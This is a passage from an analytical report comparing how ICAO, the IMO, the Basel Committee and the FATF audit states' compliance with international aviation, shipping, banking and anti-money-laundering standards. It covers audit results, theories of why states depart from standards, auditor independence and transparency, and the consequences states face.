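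Under the roadmap, the United States should give federal authorities timely access to ownership information on domestic companies and end the exemption for American owners. In August 2026, five months after the assessors' visit, FinCEN instead made the exemptions permanent, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). It also plans to delete the information it had collected on Americans, citing privacy, information security and public trust. Pycraft notes that in November the Treasury presented the evaluation as recognition of how effective the US system is. The nine passes out of 11 give that claim some support.

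### The same standard applied differently

Under Recommendation 1, a country should take stronger measures where the risk is higher, and may allow simpler ones where the risk is lower. The FATF calls this the risk-based approach.

Two countries with quite different rules on customer checks can both comply fully with the FATF's standards. Suppose that in one country many farm workers have no passport, so the government lets banks use simplified identity checks to open basic accounts for them that can hold no more than $500. The other country has large casinos that attract foreign gamblers, and it requires the casinos to find out where big customers get their money.

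Strict rules can also do harm. If the farm workers could not open accounts, they would keep using cash, which is harder for the authorities to trace. The FATF's methodology lists high financial exclusion as a risk factor for assessors to consider. In 2024 the FATF proposed revisions to encourage simplified checks where risks are lower, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *FATF Completes Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations* (2024). The FATF has since amended Recommendation 1.

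Unlike the IMO and the Basel Committee, the FATF can grade how a country uses its discretion, because the country has to justify its choices by the risks it faces and the assessors can reject the justification. The assessors found that the American exemption had no clear basis in risk.

The test's reliability depends on how well the assessors know the country's risks. A government might describe a politically powerful profession as low-risk, and a visiting team would need good evidence to contradict it. Under the methodology, assessors may note that weak courts or corruption have held a country back, but they must rate it by the same standard as every other country.

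Many countries evidently still find the risk-based approach difficult. In the 2022 review, 82% of FATF members passed the outcome on understanding and responding to risk, compared with 19% of other countries. The FATF's priorities for 2026–2028 include better use of the approach.

### Activity or less crime?

One criticism of the effectiveness ratings is that they measure what the authorities do rather than whether crime has fallen. Assessors can count prosecutions, inspections and reports of suspicious transactions, but a rise in prosecutions might mean either that the police have become better at catching launderers or that there are more launderers to catch. A country could also improve its figures by prosecuting many minor offenders while ignoring the professionals who launder money for organised crime.

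This criticism applies to the first outcome almost by definition, since a country passes it by understanding its risks and coordinating its response. The outcome on criminals' assets is closer to a real result, because confiscation takes money away from criminals. But even a large confiscated sum is hard to interpret without knowing how much they kept.

The FATF maintains that its effectiveness ratings do concern results. Assessors have to judge a country's activity against its risks, so a hundred minor prosecutions should earn little credit if the main risk is large-scale corruption. The new round gives major risks more weight, which should make it harder for countries to do well with easy cases.

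This addresses the complaint that countries can pass by being busy with the wrong things. The more basic complaint remains, because a country could pursue its largest risks energetically and still have as much laundering as before. The FATF may not be able to do much about that. Unlike air accidents, laundering is hidden, so there is no reliable count of laundered money to compare from one evaluation to the next.

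## How and why do states depart from the standards?

States often depart from shared standards, even those they helped to write. It is harder to say where these departures are concentrated, because the four bodies measure different things.

### The four sets of results

The table combines ICAO's results for the end of 2024, the IMO's analyses of its first compulsory audits, the Basel Committee's grades and adoption figures, and the FATF's 2022 review.

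| | What it measures | Headline result | Strongest area | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Share of audit questions that a state passes | Average of 68.67% across 159 states | Primary legislation (78.3%) | Resolution of safety issues (57.1%) |
| IMO | How often auditors record each shortcoming | No overall score, but the same five problem areas recur | Unknown, because the analyses rank only shortcomings | Implementation and enforcement |
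| Basel Committee | How closely national rules match the standards, and whether members have adopted them | No average; in 2014 the United States was largely compliant and the European Union materially non-compliant | Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor (in force in about 85% of jurisdictions) | Market risk (in force in more than 40%) |
| FATF | Whether the required laws exist, and whether they work | 76% of ratings satisfactory for laws, 21% for effectiveness | Laws and powers (76%) | Private businesses' precautions (satisfactory in 3% of countries) |

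The figures for compliance with the FATF's Recommendations (76%) and ICAO's standards (68.67%) are not directly comparable, because the FATF grades each Recommendation as a whole and ICAO scores individual questions. Suppose a rule contains ten detailed duties and a state meets nine. If ICAO asked one question about each duty, the state would score 90%, while the FATF would probably treat the gap as minor and count the whole Recommendation as satisfactory. If the state met only six, ICAO would give it 60%, while the FATF might count the Recommendation as a failure.

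The IMO's figures show how often auditors cite a provision, not what share of states comply with it. Auditors may cite a provision often because many states break it, or because it applies to nearly every state they visit. A Basel grade depends on the financial effect of departures from the standard, so one exemption can give a rulebook a poor grade if it affects large banks, while a dozen harmless differences may not change the grade. The IMO and Basel results also cover different groups of states, since the Basel Committee's members are mostly large economies.

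Comparisons within one programme, such as between ICAO's scores for legislation and surveillance, are safer, but they still assume that the questions on each subject are about equally hard. Comparing the FATF's two headline figures requires more care, because only the figure for laws includes later upgrades.

### Are rules in better shape than practice?

In aviation, states' laws are generally stronger than their practice. In all seven of ICAO's regions, the average score for primary legislation is higher than the scores for surveillance and for resolving safety issues. But many states do well at issuing licences, which is also part of practice. In Asia and the Pacific, states score higher on licensing (75.0%) than on primary legislation (69.0%) or operating regulations (70.1%). The weakness is mainly in the work an authority has to do after it issues a licence.

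The FATF's results show the same pattern, with exceptions such as the United States in 2026. The gap is too large to come only from how the FATF counts.

Some of this gap is probably unavoidable. A country usually has to pass a law before it can enforce it, and it may then fail to do so. Auditors also give little credit for undocumented good work. Practice would therefore tend to score below the rules even if governments took both equally seriously.

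The Basel assessments cannot confirm or refute the pattern, because the assessors review only the rules. They do show that rules can be deficient even in jurisdictions with plenty of lawyers and money.

The pattern is weaker in shipping than it first appears, because the IMO uses "implementation" more broadly than ICAO does. Implementation and enforcement account for the most shortcomings in the IMO's findings. The IMO also says that the treaty provisions auditors cite most often show "a lack of effective implementation", but these include the articles in which governments promise to pass the necessary laws. ICAO's "implementation" elements do not include legislation, so much of what the IMO calls poor implementation would count as missing rules in an ICAO audit.

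### Four kinds of departure

The reasons for these departures fall roughly into four kinds:

- Lack of staff or money: half of states have no effective process for approving the courses that lead to a first aviation licence, and ICAO gives the main reason as a lack of inspectors qualified to review them.
- Slow lawmaking: about half of states lack working procedures for amending their airworthiness regulations.
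- Deliberate choice by a capable state: the European Union exempted many derivative contracts from a capital requirement in the Basel standards.
- Latitude in the standard: some shipping rules require only that equipment satisfy the flag state, so two flags can lawfully demand different things.

Using the latitude a standard allows is on the list because it can have the same practical result as deviating from the standard, although it is not strictly a deviation. A ship or a bank can face weaker requirements in one country than in another.

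The other three kinds overlap. ICAO attributes out-of-date aviation law partly to a shortage of people qualified to help write rules. Even where a state has a procedure for updating its law, the procedure often lacks realistic deadlines or fails to bring lawyers and technical experts together. Some procedures do not explain in enough detail how to handle ICAO's letters to states. In October 2026 ICAO announced new legal guidance, according to CAPA's *Global aviation safety concerns motivate new ICAO legal guidance to improve compliance*. Such guidance could help ministries that have too few lawyers for the work.

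Help with drafting rules would do less for a government that is undecided about a rule than for one that lacks the staff to write it. The United States has people who can draft bank regulations, yet its proposal for the final Basel III rules came more than three years after the agreed date and had no implementation deadline. Delay in a rich country is better evidence of reluctance than delay in a poor one, although legislatures and lawsuits can also hold up a willing government.

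### Poor states and rich states

Lack of staff and money seems to be the main problem in poorer states. ICAO's regions are only a rough guide to national income, but the differences between Europe and Africa are large:

| ICAO region, 2024 | Primary legislation | Qualified staff | Surveillance | Resolution of safety issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5% | 67.3% | 76.8% | 70.5% |
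| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5% | 59.8% | 46.4% | 37.6% |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6% | 61.0% | 48.5% | 35.7% |

The two African regions are about thirty points behind Europe on surveillance but only six to eight points behind on qualified staff. If untrained inspectors were the whole explanation, the two gaps should be closer in size. The African regions are also only seven to thirteen points behind on the element that covers staff numbers and funding.

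In Eastern and Southern Africa, the score for qualified staff rose from 31.3% to 59.8% in ten years, while the score for surveillance rose only from 33.7% to 46.4%. Surveillance may have lagged because some authorities had only recently trained their inspectors and did not yet have a full programme of inspections to show ICAO. It may also have lagged because some governments do not want their inspectors to cause problems for the national airline, and it is impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

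Rich states are short of inspectors too. In Europe and the North Atlantic, qualified staff is the lowest-scoring of the eight elements, although the region scores higher on it than any other. A wealthy government that pays its inspectors much less than airlines would has in a sense chosen the shortage, which makes it hard to separate incapacity from choice.

The clearest deliberate departures come from rich jurisdictions, such as the EU's exemptions for derivatives and the American decision to stop collecting domestic companies' ownership information. Poor states may also depart from the standards deliberately, but an audit might not reveal it. Basel assessors ask governments to explain their deviations, whereas an ICAO auditor mainly records whether the evidence meets the requirement. In an IMO audit, a small country that kept its ship inspectorate weak to attract shipowners might look much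 like one that could not afford a better inspectorate.

### The case for help

Scholars of international law have argued for decades about why states depart from international rules, mostly in relation to treaties on arms, trade and the environment. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally try to keep their agreements, but concede that nobody can verify this. A statistical test would require deciding, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

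They think the assumption is reasonable anyway, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials generally feel bound by the law, and following an existing rule takes less work than recalculating its costs and benefits every time.

Chayes and Chayes attribute most failures to comply to treaty language that supports more than one honest reading, a state's lack of capacity, or the years that large social and economic changes take. Lack of capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change private conduct. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but it can cut sulphur dioxide emissions only by changing what power stations and drivers do, which takes legislation, detailed regulations, technical judgment and money. Most of the duties in the four audit programmes also depend on private conduct, since a state can make flying or banking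 safer only by supervising other people.

Their example of incapacity is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. Most of the rest were developing countries, and an expert group found that they needed technical help to produce the data, so punishing them would not have worked.

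Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty does not need perfect compliance. American police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit, and a treaty can likewise survive many breaches if they do not threaten its purpose. The acceptable level of compliance depends on how much states rely on one another's performance. ICAO's practice fits this fairly well, since it tolerates hundreds of ordinary findings in a state but treats an immediate danger to flights differently.

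### The case for enforcement

In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs calls this school "managerial" and says its adherents regard formal enforcement provisions as almost irrelevant. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give the fullest reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accept that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment is rare, but they do not accept that punishment is therefore unimportant.

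States choose which treaties to sign, and may prefer those that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance therefore doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary. Downs and colleagues give the example of a school orchestra that plays few wrong notes after the school board cuts its rehearsals. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so the board can't conclude that rehearsals were a waste of money. Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it requires a large change from what states would otherwise do.

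In a simple model, two countries each charge a 100% tariff and agree to reduce it. Each would gain by cheating while the other kept its word, and as the agreed cuts get larger, this gain grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariff again for a time. In one example, threatening two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

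The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies whenever a state can gain by cheating. It does not apply to pure coordination, such as standard radio phrases for air traffic controllers, because a country gains nothing by using different phrases from everyone else.

Downs and colleagues also dispute the idea that states breach agreements out of confusion or incapacity. The European Community's subsidies to oilseed producers and Japan's restrictions on beef imports broke world trade rules mainly because domestic interest groups wanted protection. Rich countries were often the main violators of fishing agreements, although they could have afforded to monitor their fleets.

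From 1954, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges remained at roughly three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. Port authorities could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and each day in port cost its operator about $20,000.

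Managerial writers also count this success as evidence for their view, because an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues agree that visibility helped, but doubt that it would have been enough without detention. Both explanations are plausible, and they cannot be separated in this case because the rules became easier to check at the same time as ships began to face detention for breaking them.

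### The theories against the audit record

The managerial theory explains more of the findings, although neither theory was designed for state audits and two of the four programmes are not based on treaties. ICAO and IMO audits commonly find untrained inspectors, outdated regulations and unsent reports, and it is hard to see what most governments would gain from these failings.

However, the evidence is somewhat biased towards the view that states depart from the standards because of ambiguity, incapacity and delay rather than by choice. Chayes and Chayes describe these causes as "defenses" that a state might offer, as a defendant would in court. The IMO's statistics on causes also come from states' own accounts, and few ministries would admit to breaking a treaty on purpose.

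Ambiguity in the standards probably matters more than the audit findings suggest, because auditors need a clear requirement before they can record a failure. ICAO mentions the complexity and wording of its own provisions as one reason states struggle to identify their differences from them.

States' need for more time is less convincing as a general explanation. Some gaps narrowed over a decade of continuous monitoring, but the average score for resolving safety issues rose by only two points. ICAO keeps changing its standards, which explains some of the lag in national law but not an authority's failure to make an airline fix a known fault.

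The enforcement theory explains departures best in finance, where states have more to gain from them. A lenient capital rule can help a country's own banks, and loose controls can attract foreign money. An aviation authority that neglects its inspections saves some money, but it usually puts its own citizens at risk. The 2014 assessments of the European Union fit the theory well, since the EU's exemptions reduced the capital its banks had to hold. The American securitisation rules fit badly. They were stricter than the standard on average and followed from an act of Congress, which suggests that a deliberate departure is not always an attempt to gain an advantage.

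Downs and colleagues also set out to explain why compliance is so high, but the average score in ICAO's audits is below 70%, and countries fail about four-fifths of the FATF's effectiveness ratings. A treaty that is shallow for a rich country may be deep for a poor one, because the same duty to inspect airlines requires a much larger change from what the poor country's government was doing before. States may therefore depart from a deep treaty because they lack the capacity to comply, as well as because they are tempted not to. A penalty does not itself provide inspectors, though it might persuade a finance minister to pay for them.

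Downs and colleagues suggest that a smaller club might cooperate more deeply if it excluded states that would often break the rules. Of the four bodies, the Basel Committee is closest to such a club. Its membership is small and capable, yet fewer than half of its members had implemented all the final Basel III standards due by September 2026. This counts against relying on selective membership alone, but not against the full proposal, which also requires members to enforce their rules.

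The remedy depends on the reason for the departure. Training might greatly help an authority with three inspectors for ten airlines. It would not have preserved the American register of company owners, because the Treasury had already collected the information and decided to delete it.

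## How independent and how open are the audits?

All four bodies depend on the governments they audit. Governments lend many of the auditors and supply most of the evidence, and in banking and financial crime they also approve the final report. The rules differ on how much a state can influence its own audit and on how much the public can read afterwards:

| | ICAO | IMO | Basel Committee | FATF |
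|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | ICAO staff and experts on loan from governments | Experts whom governments nominate | Officials from other members | National experts from other countries |
| Cost | ICAO's budget, plus voluntary gifts of money and staff | The IMO pays for travel to the country, and the state for transport within it | Members provide staff | Governments provide experts |
| Approval | ICAO, after the state comments | The audit team, but the state must accept the summary | The Committee, without the assessed member | The plenary, without the assessed country's vote |
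| Evidence from outside the government | Some exchange of data with the United States and European bodies | Very little | Banks, rating agencies and analysts | Private businesses and other credible sources |
| Open to the public | Scores and significant safety concerns (SSCs) | A chart of scores; reports only if the state consents | Full report | Full report |

### Auditors on loan

The people best qualified to audit a regulator usually work for another one. A former head of ship inspection knows which records should exist and which explanations for missing ones are plausible. ICAO doesn't have enough staff to meet the demand for audits, so it borrows experts from other regulators. According to ICAO (2025), the European Union's aviation safety agency and eight countries, including Canada, China, Saudi Arabia and the United States, have lent it experts for long periods. Thirty-one states have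 lent experts for shorter periods.

ICAO has few auditors. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* counts 114 at the end of 2024, of whom 34 were 60 or older. Only 14 could audit accident investigation, the area in which states score worst. ICAO's regular budget covers only part of the programme's cost, and the programme increasingly depends on voluntary contributions. A government short of inspectors may want back those it has lent. A donor could also, in principle, withdraw its experts after a bad audit, though this is a less ordinary risk.

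For IMO audits, governments nominate the auditors and the Secretary-General checks that they are competent. Under the IMO rules of December 2025, the audited state then receives their CVs and has to agree to the team. The state can therefore reject an auditor nominated by a hostile neighbour, but also one with a reputation for strictness. At the FATF, the president appoints the assessors and the assessed country has no say, according to the FATF. In the Basel programme, the Committee's secretariat chooses the assessors together with the team leader and must make sure that they are independent of the jurisdiction they assess.

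Shipping audits cost the audited state little. When the IMO audits Mongolia in 2028, it will pay for the auditors' flights to the country, and Mongolia will pay for their transport within it. The IMO's model agreement makes the audit subject to the availability of funding. Audits in banking and financial crime rely heavily on the time of officials whose own agencies have to manage without them.

Those officials also know that their own country will be audited. They may go easy on others in the hope of similar treatment, or a country that received a harsh report may insist that the next country be treated just as harshly. According to *Opening the Door*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom became FATF president on 1 July 2026, and British authorities expect assessors to arrive in June 2027. Since the president normally appoints the assessors,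 someone else would have to choose the team for Britain to avoid a conflict of interest.

### Postponed audits

A state that cannot choose its auditors may still be able to delay an audit. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO carried out 97 activities in its safety programme, including audits, follow-up visits and workshops, and postponed ten more at states' request. Postponements were a bigger problem in ICAO's separate security programme, which audits how states protect aviation against attacks. States asked to postpone about 30% of the security audits and obtained 34 postponements.

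ICAO tells states each June which of them it will audit the following year. Many requests to postpone came so late that ICAO could not give another state enough time to prepare, and it often had to cancel the audit without a replacement. Late requests also disrupt ICAO's selection of states by risk. A state that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to ask for a delay, so the cancelled audits may well be among the more useful ones. However, states can also have good reasons for a delay, such as an election or a natural disaster.

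An advisory group recommended that, except in exceptional circumstances, states ask to postpone an audit at least 120 days ahead or repay the costs that ICAO cannot recover. It also suggested that ICAO consider responding to a request for delay first with a formal demand for documents and then, if appropriate, with a significant safety concern (SSC). ICAO says the 2023 edition of its audit manual deals with these recommendations. In a bulletin, ICAO names the states that postpone audits, but it shows their reasons only to other member states.

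The IMO leaves the decision to other governments, acting through its Council. A state has to apply at least six months ahead and show extraordinary circumstances. But the model agreement that each state signs before its audit lets the state suspend or cancel the agreement at one month's notice. The treaties would still oblige the state to undergo an audit, but the IMO cannot proceed without a signed agreement.

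In the Basel programme, a member may ask to delay its assessment if it is about to adopt binding amendments that would bring its rules materially closer to the standards. The delay should normally last no more than three months, and the Basel Committee handbook requires a specific reason why the amendments cannot wait until after the assessment.

### Who approves the result

ICAO decides audit results after the audited state has had a chance to comment on the draft. Member states do not vote on the results, so governments have less opportunity to bargain over one another's scores than they do in the FATF, where members make the final decision.

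The FATF limits that bargaining by making the assessors' draft ratings hard to overturn. The assessed country can comment in writing and meet the assessors, and independent reviewers read the report, but the assessors alone decide which ratings to propose. The plenary can overrule them only by consensus, and the assessed country has no vote. Suppose the assessors propose a "moderate" rating for a country's supervision of banks, and the country persuades most members that it deserves "substantial". If the others still object, the rating stays at "moderate". The same rule could also let a country's allies protect a draft rating that was too generous.

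The Basel Committee also approves reports by consensus, but members who disagree cannot easily block one, because the report can record their views in a footnote if the meeting does not reach full consensus. The assessed member may speak at the meeting but takes no part in the decision. Before the meeting, a separate review team checks whether the grades are in proportion to the deviations and consistent with earlier assessments. The policy group that considers questions of method receives the draft without the grades, which should make it harder for a discussion of method to turn into lobbying over a grade. The handbook says the report "should not become a matter of negotiation" with the assessed authorities.

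The IMO gives the audited state the most control over the final text. The state must accept the summary report before anyone else receives it. The state cannot remove a finding from the full report, but it can have its objection attached.

Voting rules cannot keep politics out altogether. Fatima Busra Alsancak, who once represented Türkiye at the FATF, called it "both a technical and a political body" in RUSI's *Global AML Summit Shows Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* and said that geopolitics influences its decisions. That is one former delegate's opinion, but politics very likely does influence an organisation of finance ministries.

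### Evidence from outside the government

All four bodies start from material that the audited state supplies, so an authority could hand over its best files and withhold the rest. Whether the auditors notice depends partly on who else they can ask.

Basel assessors are in the best position to check a country's claims independently. The regulations they assess are public, and they can meet bankers without the country's officials in the room. They may also talk to accountants, rating agencies and analysts. A bank that benefits from a lenient rule has little reason to complain about it, but its competitors may. The assessors still depend on the authorities for much of the data, which in the EU's case came only as summary figures.

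FATF assessors speak to private businesses during their visit and compare the government's account with other credible sources. Statistics on money laundering are harder to check, because the police and prosecutors who produce them are also being assessed. *Do Countries Consistently Engage in Misinforming the International Community about Their Efforts* starts from money laundering figures that Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, published in 2010. Eurostat conceded that the figures did not fully meet the European code for official statistics. According to the study, the usual checks often cannot distinguish a deliberately misleading figure from a merely inaccurate one. This matters a good deal because FATF evaluations put the burden of proof on the country.

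To widen its sources, ICAO proposed a scheme in which states, regional bodies and other organisations that inspect aviation would pool their information. The participants met in October 2022 and June 2023, raised legal and technical objections, and agreed to drop the idea. ICAO still exchanges information separately with the United States, the European Commission and the EU's aviation safety agency. These partners have their own inspectors, so their information can help ICAO decide which states to audit.

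The IMO's auditors have the narrowest range of evidence, because nearly everything they see comes from the state's own officials. Foreign port inspectors regularly examine a country's ships, and their reports would be good independent evidence of how well the country supervises its fleet. But the IMO questionnaire mentions these reports only as something the state might use to find its own faults. After the audit, the IMO circulates the state's progress reports to other governments without checking them first.

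### What other governments and the public can see

ICAO has become much more open since the 1990s, when its safety reviews were voluntary and the reports confidential. Under the compulsory programme that began in 1999, ICAO gave all member governments a summary of each audit, and it later started to publish results. Anyone can now look up a state's overall score and see whether it has an unresolved significant safety concern (SSC). The detailed audit material is on an ICAO online platform open only to member states and other authorised users.

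ICAO is more secretive about security than about safety. At the end of 2024, 11 states had 24 unresolved "significant security concerns", the equivalent of SSCs for protection against attacks. ICAO's paper to its Assembly gave the totals but did not name the states, although it named all six states with open SSCs. ICAO posts the security concerns on a restricted website, and states had resolved another 17 before ICAO posted them. The difference is easy to defend, since a public list of badly guarded airports would help attackers, and a similar objection would apply to publishing some findings about AI models. But the secrecy also prevents passengers from taking the concerns into account.

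The IMO's anonymous summaries are useful for finding weaknesses that many states share, but they do not show which states have them. Under the rules adopted in December 2025, every member government receives five documents about each named state:

- the summary report
- the final audit report
- the corrective action plan
- the state's reports on its progress
- the auditors' follow-up report

The public can read the documents from an IMO audit only if the audited state agrees. The rules call for the state to decide before the audit, when it does not yet know the result. It can also ask the IMO to remove sensitive or classified information from the audit and follow-up reports before their release. If the state does not agree to publication, the public gets only a chart of scores. If the chart shows that a country scored 20% for promulgating rules, a seafarer choosing between employers can see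 that something is wrong but cannot find out what. Auditors cannot readily explain the score either, because they may speak to journalists only with the state's consent and with one of its officials present.

The Basel Committee and the FATF publish full reports. A Basel report includes the assessed authorities' response and a list of the rules they corrected during the assessment, so outsiders can follow the EU's argument with its assessors over mortgages and decide who was right. Das and Byres (2024), in *Basel Committee at 50*, describe publication as the way members show their peers and the markets that they have kept their commitments. Byres is a former secretary general of the Committee, so he is hardly neutral, but he and Das also report that some members resisted the assessments and complained that they were too mechanical.

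After the plenary approves a FATF report, all the countries in the network can check it for quality and consistency before it is published. The FATF also puts every country's ratings in one public table for easy comparison, but the discussions that lead to the ratings are closed. Transparency International's *The FATF process and low and middle income countries* relies on public documents, so it cannot comment in detail on what happens in the FATF's meetings. It also notes that the FATF's members are mostly richer countries, while most poorer ones take part through the regional bodies.

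### Do powerful states get milder ratings?

The FATF's public ratings make it possible to look for bias. Littrell (2021), in *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, converted the ratings of 106 jurisdictions into numbers and ranked the jurisdictions twice, once for their laws and once for effectiveness. Some of the differences between the two rankings are enormous:

| | Rank for laws | Rank for effectiveness |
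|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 | 4 |
| New Zealand | 72 | 6 |
| Australia | 81 | 13 |
| Canada | 83 | 24 |
| Cayman Islands | 4 | 74 |
| Mauritius | 10 | 82 |
| Vanuatu | 9 | 102 |

Littrell doubted that the United States could really be 77th on one measure and fourth on the other. Effectiveness ratings depend more on assessors' judgment than ratings of laws do, so bias could affect them more.

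Littrell tested for it with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The regression covered the 61 jurisdictions with white or black majorities and controlled for income per person, the size of the economy and the rank for laws. Small islands ranked about 20 places lower on effectiveness than otherwise similar jurisdictions, and black-majority countries about 22 places lower. Both results were statistically significant. A small island with a black majority would therefore rank about 42 places below a comparable white-majority country that is not a small island. Littrell stresses that a racial difference in ratings is not the same as racism.

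The evidence that powerful states get favours is much weaker. The four English-speaking countries at the top of the table ranked 16 to 18 places higher on effectiveness than the other factors would predict, depending on the version of the regression, but this was not statistically significant. Larger economies did not do significantly better either. The four countries also ranked 58 places lower on laws than their size and wealth would suggest, so their peers evidently had not treated them leniently there. Littrell did not test whether assessors favour their own country's allies.

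The racial and small-island results also call for caution. The regression has up to six explanatory variables and only 61 cases, and Littrell admits that critics could fairly accuse him of torturing the data. The sample leaves out most of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. More importantly, the regression includes no independent measure of how good a country's police and courts are, or of how much money criminals launder there. A small island with a large offshore financial sector may have excellent laws but too few investigators to enforce them, and would then deserve its low rating. Littrell also worked for the central bank of The Bahamas, a small island state with a black majority, although he wrote in a personal capacity.

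A better test would compare the assessors' draft ratings with the final ones and check whether the changes followed alliances or the assessors' nationality. Researchers would need access to the drafts and the plenary's discussions.

Littrell's results do not necessarily apply to the other three programmes. ICAO's audits leave less room for favouritism because the auditors work through standard questions, but they still have to judge whether a state's evidence is good enough. ICAO has its quality management audited against an international standard, which gives some reassurance about consistency. Of the states that gave feedback, 94% were satisfied with its work, but this gives no such reassurance, since lenient auditors would probably please states even more.

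The Basel Committee has too few members for a statistical test to reveal much, and its best-known cases conflict. In 2014 it failed the European Union, despite the EU's nine members on the Committee, but gave the United States credit for rules that were still proposals. The IMO's audits are the hardest for outsiders to test, because the public summaries do not name the states. The charts planned for the second cycle will at least let researchers compare countries' scores.

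## What happens to a state that fails?

None of the four bodies can fine a state, ground its airlines, detain its ships or close its banks. A bad audit result has consequences for a state only if others act on it, or on checks of their own. In aviation and shipping, those who act are mostly foreign regulators. In money laundering they are mainly foreign banks, and in banking hardly anyone acts.

### Restrictions on airlines

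Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states must recognise one another's certificates and licences only if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. A significant safety concern (SSC), ICAO's warning of an immediate risk, gives other governments a reason to doubt that a state's requirements meet those standards. ICAO lets each government decide how to respond. One may refuse the country's airlines new routes, another may inspect their aircraft more often, and a third may do nothing.

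The United States and the European Union also make their own assessments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign aviation authorities since 1992. It covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or carry passengers under a US airline's flight code. Like ICAO, the FAA examines the authority rather than the airlines. It uses ICAO's standards but gives only two grades, Category 1 for authorities that meet the standards and Category 2 for those that do not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. US airlines must also remove their codes from those airlines' flights.

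The FAA's two grades give much less detail than ICAO's 790 questions, but a government can see exactly what it would gain from the better one. Comoglio (2026) reported in *FAA Completes Safety Audit Of Kazakhstan Aviation System* that the FAA completed a five-day audit of Kazakhstan in autumn 2026. The audit was a step towards Category 1, the better grade, and US flights by Air Astana, the country's main airline.

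The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline or, if it has lost confidence in a national authority, every airline the authority has certified. In 2007 it banned all Indonesian airlines. It readmitted a few in 2009, including the national carrier Garuda, and cleared the last in 2018. The European Commission decides with the help of experts from the member states, who consider ICAO's audits alongside other evidence, such as inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports.

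### Thailand's ten years

Thailand shows how much the responses can vary, and how long some of them last:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | ICAO audits Thailand and finds serious faults in how it certifies airlines |
| March 2015 | Japan and South Korea start refusing new routes and charter flights by Thai airlines |
| June 2015 | ICAO publishes the SSC |
| October 2015 | Thailand replaces its aviation department with a new Civil Aviation Authority |
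| December 2015 | The FAA moves Thailand to Category 2; the EU decides not to ban any Thai airline |
| October 2017 | ICAO withdraws the SSC |
| April 2025 | The FAA restores Category 1 |

Japan and South Korea acted before the public knew about the SSC, because ICAO informs member governments first. Their restrictions fell mainly on airlines that were trying to grow. NokScoot, a new low-cost airline, had planned its business around routes to the two countries but could not start flying to Tokyo until June 2018. It closed in 2020, having never made an annual profit, although the pandemic and strong competition were also major causes.

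The new authority had to recertify the country's international airlines, and those not recertified by September 2017 had to stop flying abroad. This penalty from their own regulator was probably harsher for the airlines than those most foreign governments had imposed.

The harm to Thailand is harder to see. Foreign arrivals rose from about 25 million in 2014 to about 30 million in 2015, partly because political unrest and a military coup had reduced arrivals in 2014. Tourists could still come on foreign airlines or on the Thai airlines' existing routes. The FAA's downgrade also had little immediate effect, because Thai Airways had ended its last US route about a month earlier. However, the downgrade kept Thai airlines from starting US flights for more than nine years, including the seven and a half years after ICAO withdrew its warning.

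### Port inspections

Shipowners have more to fear from port inspections than from IMO audits. Under port state control, officials board foreign ships, check their certificates, equipment and crew, and can detain a ship until the owner fixes serious faults. They apply the treaties' standards to all visiting ships, even those from countries that have not joined the relevant treaty.

Port authorities cannot inspect every ship, so they choose which ones to inspect partly by flag. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a group of mainly European port authorities, publishes white, grey and black lists of flag states each year. A state's list depends on how often members detained its ships over the previous three years.

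In 2011 the group introduced a points system for individual ships, in which five points made a ship high-risk. A 15-year-old oil tanker, for example, gets two points for its type and one for its age. If its flag is among the worst on the black list, it gets two more and becomes high-risk, even if inspectors have never found a fault on it. Under a white-listed flag, the same tanker has three points and is standard-risk. High-risk ships were due for inspection about every six months, and standard-risk ships about once a year. The group also bans ships from its members' ports after repeated detentions, and does so sooner for ships under black-listed flags.

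Sailing under a flag with a poor record therefore costs even careful owners money. They can move their ships to another register, and the flag state then loses their fees. This gives a flag state a commercial reason to supervise its ships properly, as long as its customers trade with ports that inspect ships well. Owners who avoid those ports may prefer a flag state that supervises them loosely.

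The IMO's audits play only a small part in this. A ship could qualify as low-risk, and so be inspected least often, only if its flag state had undergone an IMO audit, but the result did not have to be good. Relying on inspections instead is sensible, partly because an audit may be nine years old, while the detention figures are updated annually. Panama will not have its next audit before July 2035, but port inspectors board Panamanian ships all the time. An inspector's legal power also depends on the condition of the ship, so one with working lifeboats and a competent crew can sail however badly its flag state did in an audit.

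### The grey and black lists

The FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses in their controls. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix the problems under increased monitoring. The "black list" names countries whose weaknesses are so serious that the FATF calls on other countries to protect themselves.

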